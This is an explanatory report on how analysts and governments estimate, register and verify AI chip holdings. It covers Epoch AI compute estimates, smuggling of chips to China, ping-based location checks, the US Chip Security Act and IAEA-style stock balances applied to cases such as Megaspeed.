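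CoreWeave, a large company that rents out AI chips, publishes its power capacity. It added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. That is about twice the 700 watts an H100 or H200 draws, because servers and networks need power too. For 2025 CoreWeave gave only its power capacity, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that by assuming that CoreWeave bought roughly the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China. The estimate for the end of 2025 is 852,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 811,000 to 866,000. By this estimate, the chips in operation should have earned about $4.9 billion in rent that year, which is close to CoreWeave's revenue of $5.1 billion. The range looks too narrow, because it doesn't account for the possibility that CoreWeave bought a different mix.

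By this method, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Roughly a quarter of the compute from Nvidia chips has no identified owner. Much of it probably belongs to dozens of small cloud companies. Most smuggled chips appear to pass through server assemblers or small cloud companies in Asia, so the owners hub has the least detail on the owners that export-control officers most need to know about.

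Estimates of how much compute each developer uses depend on how much the developer discloses. OpenAI says its compute drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2023 figure into 103,000 H100-equivalents and the 2025 figure into 1.74 million. Compute per megawatt rose by nearly 80% over those two years as newer chips arrived, so converting power into compute requires knowing which generation is installed. For SpaceXAI, which uses its own large sites, the 90% range is only 551,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the lab and everything else.

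### Customs records

Customs records can show which country the chips went to. An analyst adds up a country's imports under the trade codes for AI hardware, subtracts re-exports and adds domestic production. In its imports hub, which opened in October 2026, Epoch AI uses customs and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made.

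The main difficulty in estimating compute from trade data is that no trade code covers only AI chips. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* uses three codes that cover servers, graphics processors and parts. These codes also include ordinary computers and leave out AI hardware that importers declare under other codes.

Two governments can also record the same trade differently. In July 2025 the US recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under the first of those codes, while Taiwan recorded only $3.9 billion of exports to the US. Under the second code, the US recorded $1.0 billion and Taiwan $4.6 billion. Across all three codes, the totals were close, at $12.9 billion in the US records and $13.3 billion in Taiwan's. The two governments seem to have recorded much the same goods under different codes, so an analyst who compared only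 the first code would have found a $5 billion gap that had little to do with missing goods.

Countries may record the same servers under different trade codes, which makes it hard to tell whether a gap between their figures reflects smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI describes this as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it would be stronger evidence of smuggling if it remained after adding up Malaysia's exports to China under every code it might have used for the servers.

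A sudden rise in trade is also ambiguous. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia was building data centres at the time but was also a suspected smuggling route. Customs records end at the border, so they can't show which servers stayed in the country.

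### The OECD's count of cloud regions

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has developed a cheaper way for governments to find out what AI compute is available on their territory. Researchers check the websites and customer interfaces of nine cloud providers, which receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services. They list each provider's cloud regions (the locations where it offers services) and the types of AI chip available in each.

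The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* reports a smaller pilot from 2023, which found 187 cloud regions run by six providers in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries had chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more had chips suitable only for running them. The other members had no public cloud compute for AI.

This method is unlikely to be wrong about what it covers, because providers have a strong incentive to advertise what they sell. But it doesn't count chips, so a region with 100 H100s gets the same entry as one with 100,000. It also leaves out private clusters such as SpaceXAI's. A ministry could use it to find out whether local companies can rent suitable chips in the country, but not to estimate how large a training run the country could support.

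### Buildings, cooling and power

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they need so much cooling and power. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, according to the *Methodology* for its data centre hub. In the images, its staff look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Older images show when each building got its roof.

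They then estimate the power available to the computing equipment (IT power), and from that the number of chips:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and networks

The size and number of fans give the cooling capacity. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model calculates 210.5 megawatts of cooling from these figures. The water flow listed in a permit for the building is equivalent to about 212 megawatts.

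Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Comparing several sources helps catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

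The type of chip matters as much as the power. A hundred megawatts can run about 68,000 H100s or about 48,000 B200s, which provide as much compute as 120,000 H100s. If a company hasn't said what it installed, Epoch AI infers the chip type from what the owner was buying at the time. Epoch AI puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest site it covers, at 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 1,200 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's less efficient chips at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or fewer than 500 per megawatt.

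This method misses some sites. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans, yet a single one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Many sites below 100 megawatts are also unreported. Even at a well-documented site, the listed user may be a guess. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as the user and marks the entry "speculative".

In early December 2026, the hub covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because the world total, which comes from the sales hub, is itself an estimate. Coverage has still improved a good deal since 2025, when Federal Reserve staff used Epoch AI's earlier data on AI supercomputers and put that dataset's coverage at 10–20%.

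### Chips smuggled to China

US export controls bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to China without a licence, so official sales figures for China don't include smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. The estimate covers only chips physically in China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is generally legal.

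Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways, one based on diversion from the legal supply chain and the other on resale. The two estimates should roughly agree, because each smuggled chip has to be diverted and then sold or handed over to a user in China.

To estimate how much compute was diverted to China, Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025. These cases cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 90% of that capacity. Epoch AI reduced the total because many of the allegations are unproven and some chips may never have reached China. It then divided by the share of smuggling that comes to light, for which it assumed a median of 25%. The result was 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6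 million.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on studies suggesting that 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud come to light. It argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, since catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, while a note gives 10% to 60%.

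The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. A median of 530,000 H100-equivalents at a 25% detection rate implies that the detected cases accounted for about 130,000 after the reductions. The same cases would imply a total of 1.3 million if only 10% of smuggling were detected, about 220,000 at 60%, and about 165,000 at 80%.

To estimate resale, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it used 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It took most of these figures from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. Press reports partly support the number of sellers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later and spoke to 11.

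Fewer reports counted sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened that range to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July, when the US had banned the H20 as well and the Financial Times reported that one seller had sold almost $400 million of chips. It then raised the total to include the chips that never pass through these sellers, which it assumed were about 18% of those smuggled. The estimate was 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

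Epoch AI ran both calculations thousands of times with random values for each uncertain input and averaged the results, giving more weight to diversion. Averaging produces a narrower range than either estimate's, because a high value from one is often averaged with a lower value from the other. The narrower range is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. But prosecutors and journalists both struggle to find a Chinese company that smuggles chips for its own use through its own shell company. If there are many such schemes, both estimates are too low and the combined range is too narrow.

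ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave an alternative estimate, also in 2026. The table compares it with the estimates from CNAS and Epoch AI, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
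| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates differ less in number of chips than in H100-equivalents because they assume different mixes of chip models. Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed. ChinaTalk also counted each of the roughly 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as one H100, although Epoch AI interprets that estimate as including about a third A100s, which are much weaker.

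The agreement between the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's numbers for sellers and their sales. If CNAS misjudged the Chinese market, all three are wrong in the same direction.

A single case can also change the estimate. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro case became public. Later research may change the figures again. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, studied chip diversion using six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the true volume.

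A measured detection rate would help more than longer lists of known cases. Inspectors could get one by picking servers at random from Nvidia's deliveries to small cloud companies in Southeast Asia and checking whether they were still there. If they looked for 400 servers and couldn't account for 40, the missing share would be about 10%, give or take three percentage points. Comparing that share with the cases already known would give a detection rate for this route, though servers can go missing for reasons other than smuggling. Court findings on how many of the allegedly diverted chips reached China would also help, as would a new count of sellers.

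ChinaTalk proposes that the US require cloud companies to identify their customers, and require Nvidia to tell the government who uses the chips in Southeast Asia's smaller clouds. This would mainly narrow a different estimate, of the compute that Chinese companies use remotely, which ChinaTalk puts at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. It would also reveal which cloud companies have bought many more chips than their customers could be using.

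### Using estimates to check declarations

Outside estimates are most reliable for trends, because a constant percentage error doesn't affect the growth rate. If Epoch AI's prices were always 10% too high, its chip counts would be too low, but Epoch would still be right that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

A government can also use satellite estimates to test what companies declare. If an operator declares 100 megawatts of IT power and a satellite estimate comes to 180, the difference is larger than the method's usual error and justifies a visit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends this kind of independent check as one of several methods for monitoring future AI agreements. The check would not catch an operator that left out a tenth of its chips. At Colossus 2, a tenth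 is nearly 150,000 H100-equivalents, more than the whole Horinger site.

Estimates of this kind can't trace a particular server. When a small cloud company in Malaysia buys 500 servers and sends them on to China, the transfer changes neither Nvidia's revenue nor the estimate of world sales. The owners hub shows smuggled chips as a separate category but gives only an estimated total, so an investigator can't use it to learn which servers left or who last had them.

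## Government chip registers and location checks

To learn which servers went missing and who last had them, an investigator needs a register of each chip's holder and address. A state could build one from reports by manufacturers, sellers and owners, then check the entries against the chips themselves. In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to authorizing, but not requiring, the Commerce Department to keep such a register of exported AI chips.

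### From the factory to a declared site

Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a directory of AI chips in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on how governments could verify limits on large training runs. Inspectors can examine the chips a developer declares, but they also need to know whether it has others. Shavit's plan would track chips from the few factories that make them and record who owns each one, so that nobody could build up a large stock without inspectors knowing.

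A register of this kind needs a report at each of these events:

| Event | Who reports | What goes in the register | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | Identifier, chip model, date, public key | Factory output |
| Sale | Seller and buyer, separately | New owner, date, destination | The other party's report, customs documents |
| Installation | Operator | Address, server, date | A location check or a visit |
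| Move or repair | Operator | New address, or the replacement's identifier | Records of the carrier or vendor |
| Scrapping | Owner | Date, recycler | Recycler's certificate |

The identifier should be hard to copy. An owner could hide a missing chip by printing a second label with its serial number and putting it on a cheap card. If the register also stores the chip's public key, an inspector can use attestation to check that the chip is the registered one.

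Separate reports from seller and buyer catch careless errors, such as a shipment of 4,000 chips that the buyer enters as 400, but they don't catch smuggling. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia correctly reports the arrival of 4,000 chips and then sends 3,000 of them to China. Neither party to the second deal will report it, so the register will keep listing all 4,000 in Malaysia until someone checks the chips or the site. The investigator can then use the register to look up the identifiers of the 3,000 missing chips and the name of the company that has to account for them.

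A register that starts at the factory also omits every chip made before the register opened, unless the owners declare them. The share of capacity it misses shrinks quickly while production is growing. Additions to the world's capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If they had always grown at that rate and continued to do so, and no chips were retired, a register of new chips alone would cover about 60% of capacity after one year and 84% after two.

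### Locating a chip by ping

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. The method that lawmakers discuss most is the ping, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
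3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key in the register.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.
5. Other landmarks repeat the check. Each one draws a circle on the map, and the chip must lie inside all of them.

The conversion uses the speed of light in optical fibre, which is about 200 km per millisecond:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

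A reply after 10 milliseconds leaves at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 km. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer, because the signal would have to travel faster than light does in the cable.

A landmark in Singapore would work well for checking a chip declared in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply within 4 milliseconds would show that the chip was no more than 400 km away, which rules out China. Sites near a border are harder to check because the reply must arrive sooner. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to show that a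 chip was on the Vietnamese side of the border.

Pings are too coarse to confirm an address. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a US think tank, puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the formula above, a radius of 20 miles (32 km) requires a round trip of 0.32 milliseconds, and every extra millisecond the chip spends on its signature adds 100 km to the radius. A server moved from its declared data centre to a warehouse across town would therefore still pass. This may not matter much for export controls, where the main question is which country the chip is in, but a security team tracing stolen weights needs to know the building.

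The calculation assumes that the signal travels by fibre. Radio signals cover about 300 km per millisecond, so a government with its own chain of microwave links could pass the 10-millisecond test from up to 1,500 km away. An owner who had extracted the chip's key could cheat more easily, by answering from a computer near the landmark. Both methods are probably beyond a small smuggling company, but a verifier checking on a state should assume the higher speed and shouldn't rely on pings alone.

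### Chips that do not answer

Like attestation, a ping can find only a chip that is switched on and connected. It misses chips that are in storage, in transit or turned off, and a smuggler can unplug a server before shipping it. The landmark then gets no reply, but a missing reply also has many innocent explanations, such as a dead chip, a power cut, a new firewall or a site kept off the internet for security.

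Suppose a register covers 100,000 chips and 2% do not respond to location checks on an ordinary day. If smugglers removed 500, the unresponsive group would grow from 2,000 to 2,500. An analyst would notice if all 500 stopped responding in the same week at one site, but could easily miss them if they disappeared a few at a time over a year.

The register therefore needs a rule for chips that don't respond to pings. Owners could report planned shutdowns in advance and get a fixed period, say two weeks, to bring any other unresponsive chip back online or explain why it isn't responding. After that, an inspector would check in person. Chips in storage need a physical count, and shipments need an expected arrival date so that the register can flag late deliveries automatically.

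A fixed deadline also stops owners from leaving a chip's state as "under repair" for a year. The register should list the date of each chip's last valid reply next to its declared address. If it lists only "verified", a reader can't tell a chip that replied today from one that last replied months ago.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that it could indicate which country the chips were in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the software, but it gave no start date.

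TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the customer installs an open-source program on its servers to read data from the chips and send it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The system estimates the chips' location from this data and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Neoclouds can then use the results in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

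Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is less than 2% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, although many of those are in the United States, where the new requirement doesn't apply. The program works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but TecnoAndroid reports cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For Hopper chips such as the H100, Nvidia has to trust data from a server the customer controls.

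Nvidia would also be checking on its own customers, and it would lose sales if it found too many violations. BIS would have a more reliable record if it ran the landmarks itself or had someone independent of both Nvidia and the customer run them.

### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for AI chips that leave the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a House version followed about a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced that version on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42–0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June the House sponsor, Representative Huizenga, offered a revised text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print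 119–33*, 2026).

In early December the Chip Security Act was not yet law. The House had passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate's version had stalled a week earlier, when a vote to begin debate failed 50–46, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Leaders of both chambers then negotiated a final package and approved adding the Act to it. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December, Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard.

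Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but Defense Daily described support for this one as tenuous in a headline on the page for *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. Eastland's sources said the Act and two related bills had changed very little, so the June text is a good guide to the final text, though details may differ.

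Under the June text, Commerce must require each exported chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has illegally diverted it. Commerce can choose among these:

- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- regular attestations by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another reliable body that all the chips are accounted for
- pings from a trusted landmark server
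- any other mechanism, or combination, that gives significant confidence

Commerce can set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept attestations from a large American cloud company in Germany and demand pings and audits from a new one in Malaysia. An attestation here is a company's signed statement, which is much weaker evidence than a cryptographic attestation. Before accepting one from a US company, Commerce has to determine that the company keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The company would still be vouching for its own list, so an auditor would want independent evidence to check it against.

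The bill now allows more time and flexibility than it did in 2025. The table compares the June 2026 text with the original House bill, which is available in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). Deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law unless otherwise noted.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Location verification | Compulsory | One option |
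| Reports to BIS of diversion or tampering | Compulsory within 180 days | Commerce may require them, in a rule due within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Adoption of stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Compulsory within two years of the study | Optional within two years of the study |
| Register of each chip's location and current end-user | Optional | Optional |

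The June text adds two earlier steps, a report to Congress on the planned mechanisms within 210 days and proposed regulations within 270 days. If the president signed the Act at the end of December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027, the proposed regulations in late September, and the requirement at the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030.

The optional last row matters most to anyone hoping to use the register. Commerce could meet its obligations under the Act by accepting audits and attestations, without compiling the results into a single list. If it wanted one, it could require designers, sellers, exporters and others in the supply chain to supply the information. Commerce can also waive any of the Act's requirements if it finds that they unduly burden US competitiveness and meets some further conditions, but it must give Congress 30 days'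 notice and a quantitative justification.

Even a full register under the Act would have large gaps. The requirements don't apply to chips in the United States, where most of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up. A smuggler could therefore buy servers from an American reseller and illegally ship them abroad with chips that didn't need a mechanism. Chips already abroad when the rule took effect also seem to be exempt from the mechanism requirement until someone re-exports or transfers them, although Commerce could still verify their location.

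### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, Foster described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

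Public evidence suggests that chip location tracking is feasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own TPUs (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Independent experts interviewed by Reuters for *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available. Nvidia has also decided to require its overseas customers to use Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard for the industry to keep arguing that country-level tracking can't be done.

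Alphabet is tracking chips in its own data centres, where it controls the software and has no reason to falsify the results. It is less clear whether location checks will work on an owner who is trying to defeat them. Trade associations want proof that the checks work at global scale before any requirement takes effect. The Action Fund replies that nobody can get such proof without deploying the system. As a reasonable compromise, Commerce could begin with small cloud companies in a few countries and compare the location pings with physical counts.

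The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that tracking mechanisms could give attackers a new way in. The concern is serious because the tracking program may run on the same servers that hold a developer's weights, and it has to communicate with the outside. The risk depends on the program's design, since one that can only return a signature and a few readings gives an attacker much less than one that can receive commands.

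The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require hardware changes, a remote off switch, or anything else that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that Commerce could use on-site audits for sites that their owners keep offline. None of this protects the register itself, which a spy or saboteur could use to locate the chips, so Commerce would have to restrict access to it and log every search.

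Lawful companies would bear most of the cost of the checks, but pings should keep it low. CSET concluded in September 2026 that pings were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Fleet Intelligence is free. Companies might also benefit from the checks. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* presents the Act as a basis for "trusted trade" with US partners, and under the June text, Commerce would recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with these mechanisms.

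Nvidia has also suggested that the problem is too small to justify much effort. In October it called the known diversion insignificant next to China's existing computing capacity, according to Infobae. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute, but that figure depends on an assumed detection rate. Even so, the known allegations alone covered 282,000 H100-equivalents, and smuggling on that scale would justify location checks that use a free program and an occasional ping.

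Supporters of tracking also criticize the bill, for being too slow. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects to the longer deadlines and wants the register of locations and end-users to be compulsory. The deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster, and Rehman urges Americans to press for that. The register would cost little extra once companies were already reporting, and it's hard to see a good reason to collect proof that each chip is in the right place without keeping a list of those places.

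The Chip Security Act would only reveal that a chip was somewhere it should not be. Foster wants to go further and plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. This might stop a smuggled chip from working, but it might also stop a lawful one if the licence system failed.

### The Commerce and Malaysian rules

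A location check does not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and every chip will still pass the check because it is at its declared site. By ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese companies probably use at least as much compute this way as smugglers have brought into China.

New Commerce Department rules on such remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid. Eastland describes them as a first step towards blocking Chinese companies from clusters that could train advanced models. Martin reports that they concern Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, but Nvidia says it will apply them worldwide. Nvidia also supports legislation to give the rules explicit authority in federal law. To comply, a cloud company has to know who its customers are, and a government would need the same information to add a user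 to each entry in its register.

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that anyone who exports or transships high-performance US AI chips, or moves them through the country, needs a strategic trade permit. Malaysian law also requires people to give 30 days' notice before they export an unlisted item that they know or reasonably suspect will be misused.

The permits record only lawful departures. A smuggler who labels AI servers as ordinary computers won't apply for a permit, so the permit records alone wouldn't reveal the smuggling. To learn how many chips should still be in the country, Malaysia would need to combine the permits with its import records. If importers had brought in 50,000 chips and permits covered the departure of 5,000, about 45,000 should remain, less any that owners had scrapped. If inspectors could find only 40,000, they would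 need to account for the other 5,000.

### What a treaty would add

An export-control register covers one country's chips abroad, but an agreement to limit AI development would also have to cover chips at home, including those of the countries enforcing it. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22.

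The draft would require each country to move all clusters more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites. Two ordinary eight-chip servers reach that limit. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and five years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster that small could therefore do some fine-tuning but could not realistically carry out a banned run. Hiding a large run would take many such clusters working together.

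Consolidating chips at a few hundred large sites lets inspectors count them far more reliably than if they were spread across tens of thousands of offices and university departments. It also makes a large cluster anywhere else a violation, whatever the cluster is used for. However, those offices and departments would have to give up their own machines and rent capacity at a declared site.

The draft also calls for continuous verification at the declared sites, to confirm that the chips are still there and to establish what they are running. Pings might show that a chip was in the right region, but inspectors would need other evidence, such as power readings and workload records, to detect a forbidden training run. Monitoring of new chips would start at the factory, much as Shavit had proposed, so that they could go straight to declared sites.

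Rehman argues that records under the Chip Security Act could later help to verify a treaty. They would give inspectors an initial list of exported chips, but the United States would have to list its domestic chips from scratch, and China would have to list those made by Huawei and others. China would also have to declare smuggled Nvidia chips. It would have little reason to do so if US prosecutors could use the declaration against the suppliers, so the treaty would probably need to prevent that.

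A treaty can tolerate far fewer omissions than an export-control agency. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China. If 1% of that compute stayed off the register and someone networked it into a single cluster, it could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than five days.

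## Checking the record against the machines

A register entry can be wrong, so someone has to check it against the machine it describes. Nuclear inspectors have done this kind of checking for more than fifty years, with material that some governments wanted to hide, and much of their method works for chips.

### Book stock and physical stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, relies on a simple balance. The operator of a site records everything that enters and leaves, and from time to time counts what is there. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, compares the two totals:

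book stock = last physical count + arrivals since − departures since

unexplained difference = book stock − new physical count

The operator counts the material. Inspectors then compare the operator's records with reports from the sites that sent or received it, and measure a sample of the items.

For powders and liquids, the unexplained difference is almost never zero. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, its balance could be off by 80 kg even if none was stolen. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. A developer's monthly balance of chip-hours has the same weakness.

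Sealed, numbered items such as fuel assemblies are easier to account for. The difference between the record and the count should be exactly zero, and any other result needs an explanation. This is also true of chips. If the balance is off by 50 chips, an auditor with a list of serial numbers can identify them.

Fakes are harder to spot among servers than among fuel assemblies, because an inspector can check a fuel assembly with a radiation detector, but a server that is switched off gives no such signal. The IAEA plans separately for items that are entirely fake and items with parts missing, because inspectors need different tests to find them. A server owner could try either, by putting a replica in the rack or by selling four of the eight GPUs from a real server and leaving the case in place.

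### The Megaspeed balance

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia within three years. In December 2025 Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with what Nvidia had found at Megaspeed's sites. The company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited in Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, according to Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI.

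| | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Stock when the company started (assumed) | 0 |
| Imports to November 2025 | 136,000 |
| Known departures | 0 |
| Book stock | 136,000 |
| Physical stock, from Nvidia's catalogue | 86,000 |
| Unexplained difference | 50,000 (37%) |

The gap of 50,000 between the two records doesn't show how many chips, if any, were smuggled. Some chips could have been in warehouses or arrived after Nvidia's staff visited. The customs records and Nvidia's catalogue may also have used different methods to count units that hold several GPUs.

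Splitting the balance by chip model raises another problem. More than half of the imports were Blackwells, so fewer than 68,000 were older chips. If all 86,000 chips Nvidia catalogued came from these imports, at least 18,000 of them were Blackwells. But Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in Megaspeed's data centres, according to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's investigation. The catalogue may have included chips in warehouses, or the two figures may come from different visits. An auditor could settle this with a list of each GPU's serial number, model, location and the date someone saw it.

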